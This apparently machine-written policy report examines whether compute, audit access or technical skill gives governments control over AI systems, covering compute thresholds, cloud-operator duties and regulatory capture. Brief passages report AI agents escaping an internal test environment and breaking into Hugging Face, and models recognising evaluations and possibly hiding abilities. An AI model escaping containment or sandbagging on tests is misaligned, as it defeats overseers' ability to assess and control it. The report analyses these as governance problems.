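# What gives a government control over AI systems: computing power, auditing or technical skill

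## What it means for a government to control an AI system

A government controls an AI system if it can stop the system, change how it behaves, or keep using it when someone else wants to cut off its access. Few governments build the systems they would like to control. Of the notable AI models produced in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts. Even in those two countries, the developers are mostly private companies.

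Nations are investing billions to rely less on foreign AI providers, as Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) observes, and much of the effort goes into data centres. Governments build them in the belief that hosting AI computing power on their own territory gives them a tool for governing AI. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins trace this belief through recent policy in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. Others emphasise auditing, which *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) describes as the main lever that public institutions have over AI they did not build. The two camps seldom argue with each other. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, describe two largely separate literatures, one about owning the technology and the other about governing it.

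### How developers make a model, and who can reach it

A general-purpose AI model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write text, produce code or operate a computer. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the model makes a mistake, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. These strengths are numbers called model weights, and anyone who has the trained weights and enough computing power can run the model. The second stage, post-training, shapes how the model responds to people, and needs less computing power but more human labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds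 of millions of dollars.

Running the finished model is a separate step called inference, which happens every time somebody asks the model a question. Newer "reasoning" models need more computing power for inference because they work through intermediate steps before they answer. So a government interested in computing power has two capacities to consider, the capacity to make a model and the capacity to run an existing one.

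Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls. Outsiders send requests to the model through a website such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets another organisation's software use the model. A tax office that uses a closed model therefore has no copy of it. The developer can fix a fault for all users at once, and it can also cut off a user's access.

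An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, such as DeepSeek's R1 from China or Meta's Llama 4 from the United States. Users can run the model and keep sensitive data on their own machines, and they can retrain it for a language its developer neglected. They can also remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall the model, because copies survive elsewhere even if a hosting site takes down the download page. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones on prominent tests, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at several months.

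### Stopping, changing, and keeping

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) recounts everyday examples of the first two kinds of control from South Korea. The country's data protection authority investigated DeepSeek for sending Korean users' data abroad without the required safeguards. A regulator that finds against a company in such a case wants to be able to stop the service, which means making it unavailable to users until the company complies.

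The second example concerns what a model tells people. OpenAI's GPT-4 told users that Japan and South Korea dispute the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets, but the South Korean government does not accept that there is a dispute. A government that wants a different answer wants to change the system. Whether or not one sympathises with this particular wish, a health ministry that wants a chatbot to stop giving out wrong doses wants the same kind of control. The Dokdo answer spurred Korean efforts to build language models at home, which a country may do when it cannot alter a foreign model.

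For the third kind, suppose a public benefits office runs on a foreign cloud provider that withdraws or triples its price. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works on AI sovereignty and institutions, lists what leaving can involve. The office may have to rewrite its applications for a different API, move large datasets, replace the systems that check identities and monitor faults, rebuild any models it had fine-tuned, and retrain its staff. The state has full legal jurisdiction over the office throughout, but it may have no practical way to change providers without interrupting payments. Governments saw this risk in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two of its models worldwide after an order from the US Commerce Department.

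The three kinds of control probably need different inputs. A legal order may be enough to stop a closed model if the developer has staff or revenue within reach of the courts. No single company could carry out an order to stop an open-weight model that thousands of people run on their own machines. Changing a model requires someone who understands what is wrong with it and someone who holds the weights, and the holder of a closed model's weights is always the developer. To keep using a model, a government needs the weights, chips to run them on, and people who can operate both, none of which an audit provides.

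The three can also conflict. Open-weight models are the easiest for a government to keep using, but they are also the hardest to stop. Malaysia hosts data centres of both Amazon Web Services and China's Alibaba. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, interprets this as a hedge, because Malaysia would still have the other superpower's services if either threatened to cut access. The drawback is that American and Chinese law may both apply to infrastructure in Malaysia.

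### What "AI sovereignty" means

Governments usually discuss control over AI as "AI sovereignty", a term with no settled meaning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares two common definitions. The World Economic Forum's is about relying less on foreign technology by developing capabilities at home. IBM's is about the capacity of a nation or organisation to control its AI technology, and does not specify who must build it. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) similarly distinguishes a "harder" version, in which every component is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which the government keeps some leverage over the foreign components it depends on.

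*Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI supply chain from minerals to applications and concludes that full sovereignty across it is out of reach for almost any country. The paper uses "AI sovereignty" to mean strategies that enhance a country's capacity to make its own decisions about AI. This is close to Stanford HAI's preferred sense, the capacity to choose one's dependencies and rearrange them if necessary. Companies also sell "sovereign" clouds and language models to governments, and Yew and colleagues worry that these companies will end up defining the word.

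"Control" can be just as vague if nobody says what it is for, a complaint Stanford HAI also makes. This report therefore distinguishes between stopping a system, changing it and keeping it. Having any of these powers doesn't mean a government ought to have it. A state that can silence a chatbot could do so for bad reasons, and Tran rightly treats capacity and legitimacy as separate questions.

### From noticing a system to making a decision stick

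For any kind of control, a government must notice that an AI system exists, find out what it does, decide what to do about it, and enforce that decision. These steps adapt a standard scheme from the study of regulation. *The Government of Risk* (2001), by Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin, divides the control of risk into gathering information, setting standards and modifying behaviour, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019). *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) gives a similar list from engineering: observe the system, make decisions, validate them, and act.

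A government gathering information about AI has to find out that a system exists and then learn the details. It can fail at the first step without knowing it, because leading companies run models internally that are more capable than anything they sell, and outsiders know little about them. Even when a government knows about a system, the developer still has most of the facts, including what data went into training, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on the company's own tests.

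The third step requires more than information. Regulators have built several channels for receiving information, but they still have to work out what it means and whether to act on it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) takes the EU's AI Act as an example. The EU can add systems to the Act's list of high-risk uses or remove them, but it is unclear what information would lead it to do so.

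At the fourth step, a government can have legal power over an AI system without actually controlling it. Huynh borrows this distinction from the political scientist Stephen Krasner and applies it to India. In February 2026, India introduced rules that require large online platforms to use automated tools against unlawful material. In July, the BBC reported that Instagram had allegedly run paid advertisements in India that led users to child sexual abuse material. Within a day of the report, the government ordered Meta, Instagram's owner, to disable the content and explain itself within a week. The government clearly had the authority to do this, but Meta builds and runs the systems that screen advertisements, and the Indian state has no way to operate them.

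A government can also have everything it needs to control an AI system and not use it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an organisation's capacity for oversight (expertise, staff, monitoring tools) from the oversight it actually achieves, which can fall short because of cost or negligence. The paper is about oversight of research inside AI companies, but the distinction also applies to governments.

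### Compute, audit access, technical skill and legal authority

Three things might give a government control over AI systems, and they compete for its budget: compute, audit access and technical skill. Compute means the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI systems, and its usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. Audit access is what an outside examiner may see and use. With black-box access, the narrowest kind, an auditor can only send the model questions and read the answers. White-box access lets the auditor work with the model's internals, such as its weights and the calculations that lead to an answer. Outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation and the company's internal records, and a developer can grant it with or without the weights. Technical skill is the ability of a public body's own staff to test a system, interpret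 the results and judge what the developer tells them.

A country can have compute in at least four senses. It may host a data centre, own it, operate it or supply its chips, and these roles often fall to different parties. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, therefore recorded the host country and the operator's nationality separately. The host government can send in the police or refuse planning permission. The owner can sell the building or end a lease. The operator, which runs the facility or sells its capacity, deals with the AI developers who use it, and could keep records of what they do or enforce a government's rules on them. The chip supplier is usually a foreign company, whose home government can block the next shipment. Tran points out that even a state that owns the building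 outright may depend on a supplier for software, updates and security. When a minister announces "our own" data centre, the announcement typically covers only hosting and ownership.

A government can likewise have audit access or skilled staff without having both. A law or contract can grant the right to inspect, and a parliament can pass such a law quickly, but using that right takes people who know which tests to run and can tell a reassuring result from an uninformative one. According to Tran, regulators may have strong powers but too few qualified staff to use them, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise. It proposes that private auditors do most of the examining under public supervision, as they do with company accounts. A government would then need fewer experts, but surely still some, to judge whether the auditors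 did their job. Governments can also lack access. According to *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of AI systems, the country has invested heavily in compute while its oversight remains weak and its proposed law on private-sector AI has stalled. In such a case, skilled staff would have little to inspect.

Legal authority may matter more than computing power, auditing or technical skill. It is a government's power to give binding orders to a company because of where the company is based or does business. International law recognises several grounds for this authority, and Richardson and colleagues explain the two most relevant here. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that occurs or has substantial effects in its territory. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The US CLOUD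 Act rests on the nationality principle and requires American providers to disclose data they control, even if it is stored in another country. Providers outside the US can face foreign demands too. ICLE's *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026) cites *King v. OVH*, in which a provider faced a Canadian demand for data even though its headquarters and the data were in the EU.

Several governments can hold such claims over one data centre at the same time. According to Richardson and colleagues, whether a claim gives a government control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

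### A question about bottlenecks

Few people dispute that a government needs experts to control AI, even if it has data centres, and that those experts need something to examine. It is more useful to ask which input is the bottleneck, meaning the one whose increase would add most to control, given how much of the others the government already has. The bottleneck can differ between countries, and within one country it can depend on whether the government wants to stop a model or keep it. For example, an agency with idle chips and nobody to design a test gains nothing from more chips, while an agency with fifty good engineers gains little from hiring another if the developer refuses to let them in.

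No single body of evidence settles this question. Surveys of data centres show who owns and runs the world's compute, and so how much difference a new data centre makes. Auditing experiments vary examiners' access or knowledge and measure what the examiners find. The June order and the attempts by Britain and the EU to get access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, tested governments under pressure in 2026. Enforcement records from New York, the EU and China show what regulators did with powers they already had. Aviation, car making and other older industries have decades of experience with inspectors who know less than the companies they inspect.

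## The argument that compute gives control

Developers make AI models from data, algorithms and computing power, and only computing power depends on physical objects that a government can find. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) built a detailed case for governing AI on this difference. Anyone can copy a dataset or a training method at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A chip, by contrast, sits in a building, draws electricity and does one customer's work at a time. The paper's nineteen authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which policies were desirable, but their central thesis was that computing power could help governments see what AI companies are doing, steer resources between them and enforce rules.

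### Why chips are easier to govern than models

Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws more than 25 megawatts even without cooling and storage. The building can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and a power supply. Satellite images show most such buildings, although a determined state might put one underground.

Whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. Chips are also easy to count, and their number and speed limit how much training anyone can do with them in a month. By contrast, nobody has a good measure of how talented a research team is.

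Finally, very few companies can make advanced AI chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. TSMC of Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relied on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands could build.

A finished model is much harder to find or count than the chips used to train it. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run a copy on perhaps a few dozen chips, and nobody can reliably find every such copy. Even a single copy of some models might do serious damage, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules about how people use models can't be enough for the most severe risks, and that governments also need some control over training. They consider compute the easiest training input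 to track.

### Seeing, allocating and enforcing

Public information gives a government a rough idea of who has the most chips, and therefore who could train a frontier model. Mandatory reporting would give it more information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and since revoked, required companies to notify the government before training runs above 10²⁶ operations, report large computing clusters, and share the results of safety tests.

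Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international registry where chip makers and resellers would record every transfer, so that inspectors could trace smuggled chips. More ambitiously, a data centre's operator could show what kind of work its machines are doing without exposing the content. Internet traffic could help show this, because a cluster that serves customers constantly exchanges data with them, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site.

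Governments can also influence who gets the chips. They can subsidise researchers who cannot pay market prices, or direct computing capacity towards work such as defending against cyberattacks. They can use export controls to withhold chips. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022. It could do so because the supply chain has few alternative suppliers, and only a handful of governments can use export controls this way.

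It is also a crude one. The seller's government can't observe what a chip does after delivery, so it has to refuse whole countries or organisations, including those that want chips for medical research. Refusal gives the buyer a reason to develop its own chips. And an export ban on chips blocks the next shipment without stopping any model that already runs on the last one. (An export control on the model itself, which the US government used in June 2026, works differently.)

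Enforcement could go further than withholding chips. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that connect at full speed only to a limited number of others, so that nobody could assemble them into a cluster big enough for frontier training. They also describe chips that need a renewable digital licence, and training runs that start only if several parties approve. They call these ideas highly speculative. If a regulator could switch off chips remotely, a hacker might be able to do the same, and a government could abuse the power.

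Even if all of this worked, compute would help a government mainly to notice that a system exists and to enforce a decision about it. A regulator who learns that a company has used 50,000 chips for three months knows that it has run a very large computation, but not whether the resulting model gives out wrong drug doses or finds flaws in banking software.

### How a compute threshold works

A law that applies only to large training runs needs a way to measure them. The usual estimate multiplies three numbers:

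training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, essentially its weights. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of about six.

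Consider a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This model is above the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It is well below the 10²⁶ threshold in US state laws, so its developer could have extra duties under EU law but none under California's. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026).

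The same figure can be converted into chips and time. If an H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical speed, the run takes 12.5 million chip-hours, or 52 days on 10,000 chips. That is a big job for one customer, but it uses only about 1/2,000 of the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at around 20 million H100s or their equivalent.

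### What a cloud operator could do

Most AI development happens on rented chips, and outside China most of the data centres that can train large models belong to a few cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A government could therefore give cloud operators duties like those of banks under money-laundering law. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, credits an earlier paper by Heim and colleagues with setting out the roles operators could play: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers tell them, and enforcing rules.

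The operator would first check the identity of anyone who asks for a large block of chips. While the job runs, it would log the chip-hours, as it already does for billing. For the model above, the log would show about 12.5 million chip-hours. A regulator could use that figure to calculate the number of operations and compare it with the threshold. The operator would report any job over a certain size. Before a large deployment, it could ask for the results of an audit and refuse service to a developer who had none. If the regulator found a violation, the operator could suspend the account within minutes, much as web hosts shut down sites that sell illegal drugs. Sastry and colleagues want regulators rather than operators to decide who gets access, since an operator earns money from every customer it accepts.

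This seems the most practical enforcement idea in the paper because it needs no new hardware, but it has gaps. A bill for chip-hours doesn't distinguish a language model from a climate simulation. A customer might split a run between two operators so that neither sees a reportable job, and a regulator would notice only by combining their reports. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside operator to report on it. The arrangement also works only for a government with legal authority over the operator, which for most of the world is a foreign company.

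### Cheaper training, longer answers and open weights

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match the 1.8 × 10²⁵ model a year later with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The run would take 10,000 chips about nine days instead of 52. The required compute would fall below the EU's line of 10²⁵ operations after four months. For a model that needed 10²⁶ operations, this would take about 15 months.

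Legislators can lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and the AI Act allows the Commission to do so. But to keep covering the same capability, the Commission would have to lower it from 10²⁵ to about 2.8 × 10²³ operations within two years. A great many firms could do that much computation, since it takes 1,000 chips roughly eight days. A better argument for thresholds is that the largest developers benefit from efficiency too. If they use it to build stronger models rather than cheaper ones, new dangers will appear first in large training runs, which a fixed threshold will still cover. Regulators then have perhaps a year before smaller developers catch up. Sastry and colleagues suggest using such a period to build defences against what cheaper models will later be able to do.

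Fine-tuning and distillation make the problem worse. Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that distillation can produce comparable capabilities with substantially less compute, and that fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally. Neither method has to cross a compute threshold, though both need a strong model to start from.

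Developers can also use more compute to run a model instead of training it. A model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so 50,000 tokens of reasoning take our example model about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about a billionth of its training run. The developer can have the model try a hard problem a hundred times and keep the best answer without adding to the total counted under the law. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers straight away might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses repeated attempts and longer reasoning. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but none of the threshold regimes Ansari surveys puts any duty on running a model.

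Defenders of compute governance have a decent answer here, because running models for many people takes a lot of chips. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that running models uses about four times as much compute as training them, and suggests that heavy users may need the cloud, where operators could check their identity. Checking them would be harder than checking customers who book a cluster for two months, because a cloud company receives enormous numbers of small requests, many from other programs, and close monitoring would intrude on users' privacy.

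Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and found that fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already runs commercially. Ansari did the ratings, and a second rater checked seven of them. They don't show that the technology is reliable enough for a regulator. None of the twenty mechanisms was adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs the models itself.

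Governments find it hardest to use compute to control models with open weights, because once a developer has published a model, other people can use it without any training run for a regulator to detect. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance is less effective here, and they mainly propose requiring safety measures while the developer is still training the model. This works if the developer is within the government's legal reach. A European regulator can't use cloud records to prevent a release by a Chinese company that trains in China. It could still order European cloud companies not to host the model, which would probably end a service with millions of users but wouldn't affect a person running one copy on a few servers.

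### Frontier models below the line

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably less. A member of Anthropic's staff later clarified that the total includes post-training. These figures weaken an assumption that defenders of the argument that compute gives control could make until recently, which is that frontier models come from enormous training runs.

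A law that covers only models above 10²⁶ operations would therefore miss some of the year's most capable models. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, which makes it harder to judge companies' capabilities from the outside.

The pseudonymous writer backslashN called the figures "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). One such proposal, Plan A, would have companies publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that this would be safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training needs less compute than the planners thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner.

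Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have needed more than 10²⁶ operations, and Nesov's guess for one of them is 3 × 10²⁶. If the most dangerous capabilities appear only in models of that size, the 10²⁶ threshold still covers them. This is possible, but it rests on one commenter's estimate. Nesov had also overestimated the compute used for Anthropic's mid-sized Opus models, and roughly halved the assumed number of training chips after Kaplan's article.

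Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would cover more of the Claude models but would face political opposition. A draft federal bill written by Anthropic uses that figure. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). He later said the threshold was about 100 times too low compared with leading models, which he put at around 10²⁷ operations, according to *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes). Kaplan's figures put most of this year's Claude models at less than a tenth of Sacks's 10²⁷ figure. Sacks may still be right about the startups, because efficiency is improving sixfold a year and a threshold low enough to cover every frontier model will soon cover many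 ordinary ones too.

AI companies still need compute. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million hours on an H100. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $140 million, less than 2% of the quarter's spending. Most of the money must go on other things, such as serving customers, running experiments and training models that are never released. A threshold for individual training runs therefore leaves out nearly all of this spending.

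Regulators could instead count a company's total compute and ask what it is used for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job in GPU-hours, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the share of compute that goes to each purpose. In their example, research into stronger capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20% under an agreement to slow down. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

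A chip-hour spent on safety research looks just like one spent on making a model more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) admit that the boundary between the two is fuzzy and would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little. Dean and Larsen warn that a company determined to cheat could get around basic logging, though they believe that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. So as training gets cheaper, the case for compute comes to depend on auditors who can read a company's records and on people who understand them.

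Another option is to measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A limit based on loss wouldn't become outdated as training gets cheaper. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't reflect the second stage, in which models learn much of what makes them useful, and that companies could easily game it.

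### Regulating compute and owning it

Sastry and colleagues argue that chips give regulators a convenient place to enforce rules on companies. Governments that build public data centres usually want independence from foreign suppliers instead. Politicians can easily confuse the two arguments because both start from the importance of compute, but even if chips help regulators enforce rules, that wouldn't show that public data centres make a government independent.

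A regulator can control how chips are used without owning any. The US government, for example, could require Amazon and Microsoft to report large training runs. A country that owns 10,000 chips can refuse to rent them to a developer, but it has no say over what the developer does with somebody else's chips, and the developer will rent elsewhere unless other operators apply the same rules. A country that hosts a private data centre falls between these two cases. It can order the operator to keep records, but the customer can move the next job abroad.

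Because there are so few chip suppliers, the governments with authority over them can decide who gets chips. This makes regulation possible, but it also means that a country that builds a data centre to become independent still relies on those governments to let it buy the equipment.

Efficiency gains and open weights, on the other hand, make regulation harder and ownership more useful. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality falls to a sixth each year, a public cluster of fixed size can produce better models each year. Open weights let a government skip most of the training. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 200 billion parameters takes up 400 gigabytes. Five H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold it, and a standard server with eight can run it. The public benefits office whose foreign cloud provider withdraws could keep a basic service going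 on one such server, provided that the model is good enough and somebody has already moved the software over. Serving millions of users would take thousands of chips.

The same hardware lets a government change an open-weight model. If fine-tuning takes 1% of the original compute, fine-tuning the example model would take 1,000 chips about five days. A health ministry could use this to correct wrong doses in its own copy, but not in anyone else's. Its chips would not help it change a closed model, because it would not have the weights.

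Owning compute mainly helps a government keep and change open-weight models, while regulating compute helps it stop companies within its legal reach from training or running large models. Neither lets it alter a closed model against the developer's wishes, except by threatening to cut off the developer's compute. Although Sastry and colleagues emphasize hardware, they note that extra compute also requires people who can use it effectively.

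## The argument that audit access and technical skill give control

Suppose a health ministry finds that a popular chatbot gives wrong doses for a children's painkiller. The model behind it is closed, so the ministry cannot fix it and has to tell the developer what to fix. The error might come from an outdated leaflet in the training data, from later fine-tuning, or from a search tool that brings up the wrong web page, and each cause needs a different repair. If the ministry only orders the company to stop giving wrong doses, the company could comply by making the chatbot refuse every question about medicine, which is not the change the ministry wanted.

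People who put auditing and expertise ahead of compute argue that a regulator can't order the right change to a system it doesn't understand. The developer understands the system better, but it has its own interests, such as releasing on time and keeping its methods secret.

### What the developer knows and the regulator doesn't

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. An agent acts for a principal and has information that the principal lacks. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a job candidate, who knows more about their competence than the employer does. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies the idea to governments and treats unequal information under uncertainty as the core challenge of regulating AI.

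The standard remedy is disclosure. In common law, an agent such as a lawyer or broker must keep the client informed and, in a dispute, show that it disclosed enough. An AI developer works for its shareholders and owes a regulator no such duty unless legislators create one. Regulators can also try to change the developer's incentives. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* shows that they could base rules on "testing by betting", a statistical method in which winnings from bets against a claim count as evidence that the claim is false. Regulators would still need someone to run the tests.

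Disclosure works well when secrecy is the only obstacle to assessing a system. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model that does about as well as untrained volunteers. Anyone with statistical training could assess it if they had the formula, but defendants and judges can't because the formula is a trade secret. A court or legislature could solve most of this problem by forcing the company to publish the formula.

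Disclosure about frontier models can fail because the regulator has no right to the information or because its staff can't interpret it. Solving the second problem takes years of hiring and training.

### Facts that a regulator cannot yet demand

Most AI laws apply mainly when a company releases a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how these laws treat internal deployment, where a company uses a model only within its own organisation. Internal models often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than public ones. A company might let one read its private code, write new code and start training runs. AI companies already do much of their work with internal models. Anthropic's chief executive said in 2025 that AI was writing about 90% of the company's code.

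Users, researchers and journalists notice what a public model does. When a company uses a model only internally, nobody outside sees it, so the regulator learns only what the company chooses to disclose.

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem that follows from this. A regulator normally establishes that a company falls under the law, then demands information, checks compliance and enforces the rules. To establish that the law applies, it needs to know how much compute went into the model, what the model can do, and whether staff already rely on it. But it has no power to demand these facts until it has done so.

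Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is about as much access as an auditor could want. But the department would have to know which developers to ask. The bill's penalty is a ban on releasing the model, which wouldn't deter a company that never planned to release it. Such a company could break the law for years before a whistleblower exposed it.

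State laws do somewhat better. New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. California's SB 53 has no register. Both laws require companies to review a model's risks before using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that word. Both also require a confidential summary of internal risks every quarter. A company could assess a model in January, fine-tune it daily in February, and have a much more capable model by March. The company itself decides whether the changes are big enough to report before the next summary is due.

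The EU's AI Act probably covers a good deal of companies' internal use of their own models. But according to Kwon and Casper, a developer must report a model's capabilities in detail only when it places the model on the market. If the model stays inside the company, the regulator mainly receives a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

The circle matters less for the best-known companies than Kwon and Casper's account might suggest. Only a few firms develop frontier models, and regulators can identify companies such as OpenAI without a register. They have more trouble finding out which models a known company runs internally, and compute records could help with this. If a cloud operator reports a very large job, the regulator knows to ask what it produced, though most fine-tuning would go unreported.

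AI models that a company uses internally can cause harm outside it. In July 2026, AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in an internal OpenAI test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders know a good deal about how the agents behaved because OpenAI let three investigators examine its records for six days. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calls this voluntary and notes that nobody required OpenAI to make so much detail public.

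### Reading what the developer hands over

Rost argues that even if the law changed and the developer handed over everything, the regulator might not understand what the developer had done, as principal-agent theory assumes it would. He draws on a distinction made by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between contributory expertise, which is the ability to do specialists' work, and interactional expertise, which is the ability to talk credibly with specialists without being able to do their work. Rost argues that AI regulation currently relies on interactional expertise, and that this will not be enough as models become more capable.

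If a developer reports that its new model refused 99% of dangerous requests in testing, an official with interactional expertise can ask how the company chose the requests and notice an evasive answer. An official with contributory expertise can reword the requests and rerun the test to see whether the model still refuses 99% of them, so the regulator does not have to rely on the developer's result.

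Governments can't teach this skill from a manual. Hadfield and Clark (2023) write in *Regulatory Markets* that regulators of medicines and cars can draw on long experience and established test methods, but that methods for predicting and constraining an AI system's behaviour largely do not exist yet. An agency that wants to test frontier models therefore needs researchers as well as people who can follow a procedure.

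Even very good staff can have too many systems to review. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Its reviewers can assess each one, but keeping up with all of them is hard for an agency that has lost about 15% of its workforce. Some models also behave differently during testing. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy. A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a model that fails might be hiding the ability. An auditor with the weights and the training logs may still not know how the model will behave once people are using it.

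The developer's own engineers have this last problem too. With more skill, a regulator could come to understand the model as well as the developer does, but both could still be unsure about it. I think this limits how much assurance any audit can provide, but it isn't a reason to leave the regulator less informed than the company.

Rost's evidence for the broader argument is thin, consisting of one person's ratings of six governance arrangements, from COMPAS to the voluntary commitments of AI companies. As Rost acknowledges, the arrangements for the most capable models also tend to be the newest and weakest, so regulators may be struggling because the laws are poor rather than because the models are too advanced for them to oversee.

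### How borrowed knowledge bends judgement

A regulator without enough expertise usually turns to outside experts, and most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes how this can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve private interests instead of the public. In information capture, companies overwhelm officials with technical material or show them only a favourable selection. In cultural capture, officials begin to see the company's experts as colleagues, or defer to them because of their status.

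Developers can capture a regulator without being dishonest. Suppose an agency has to write a rule on dangerous capabilities and asks developers which ones they can measure. They truthfully describe the tests they already run, and the agency writes those tests into the rule. The rule then omits any risk that no company has chosen to measure, and nobody at the agency knows enough to notice. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise observes that capture need not be corrupt, because regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know more. It adds that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies might also sway an AI regulator, since they all have livelihoods to protect from AI.

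Von Knebel's European example is the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Only four of its 52 members were ethicists. Its guidelines won praise around the world, but the group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision".

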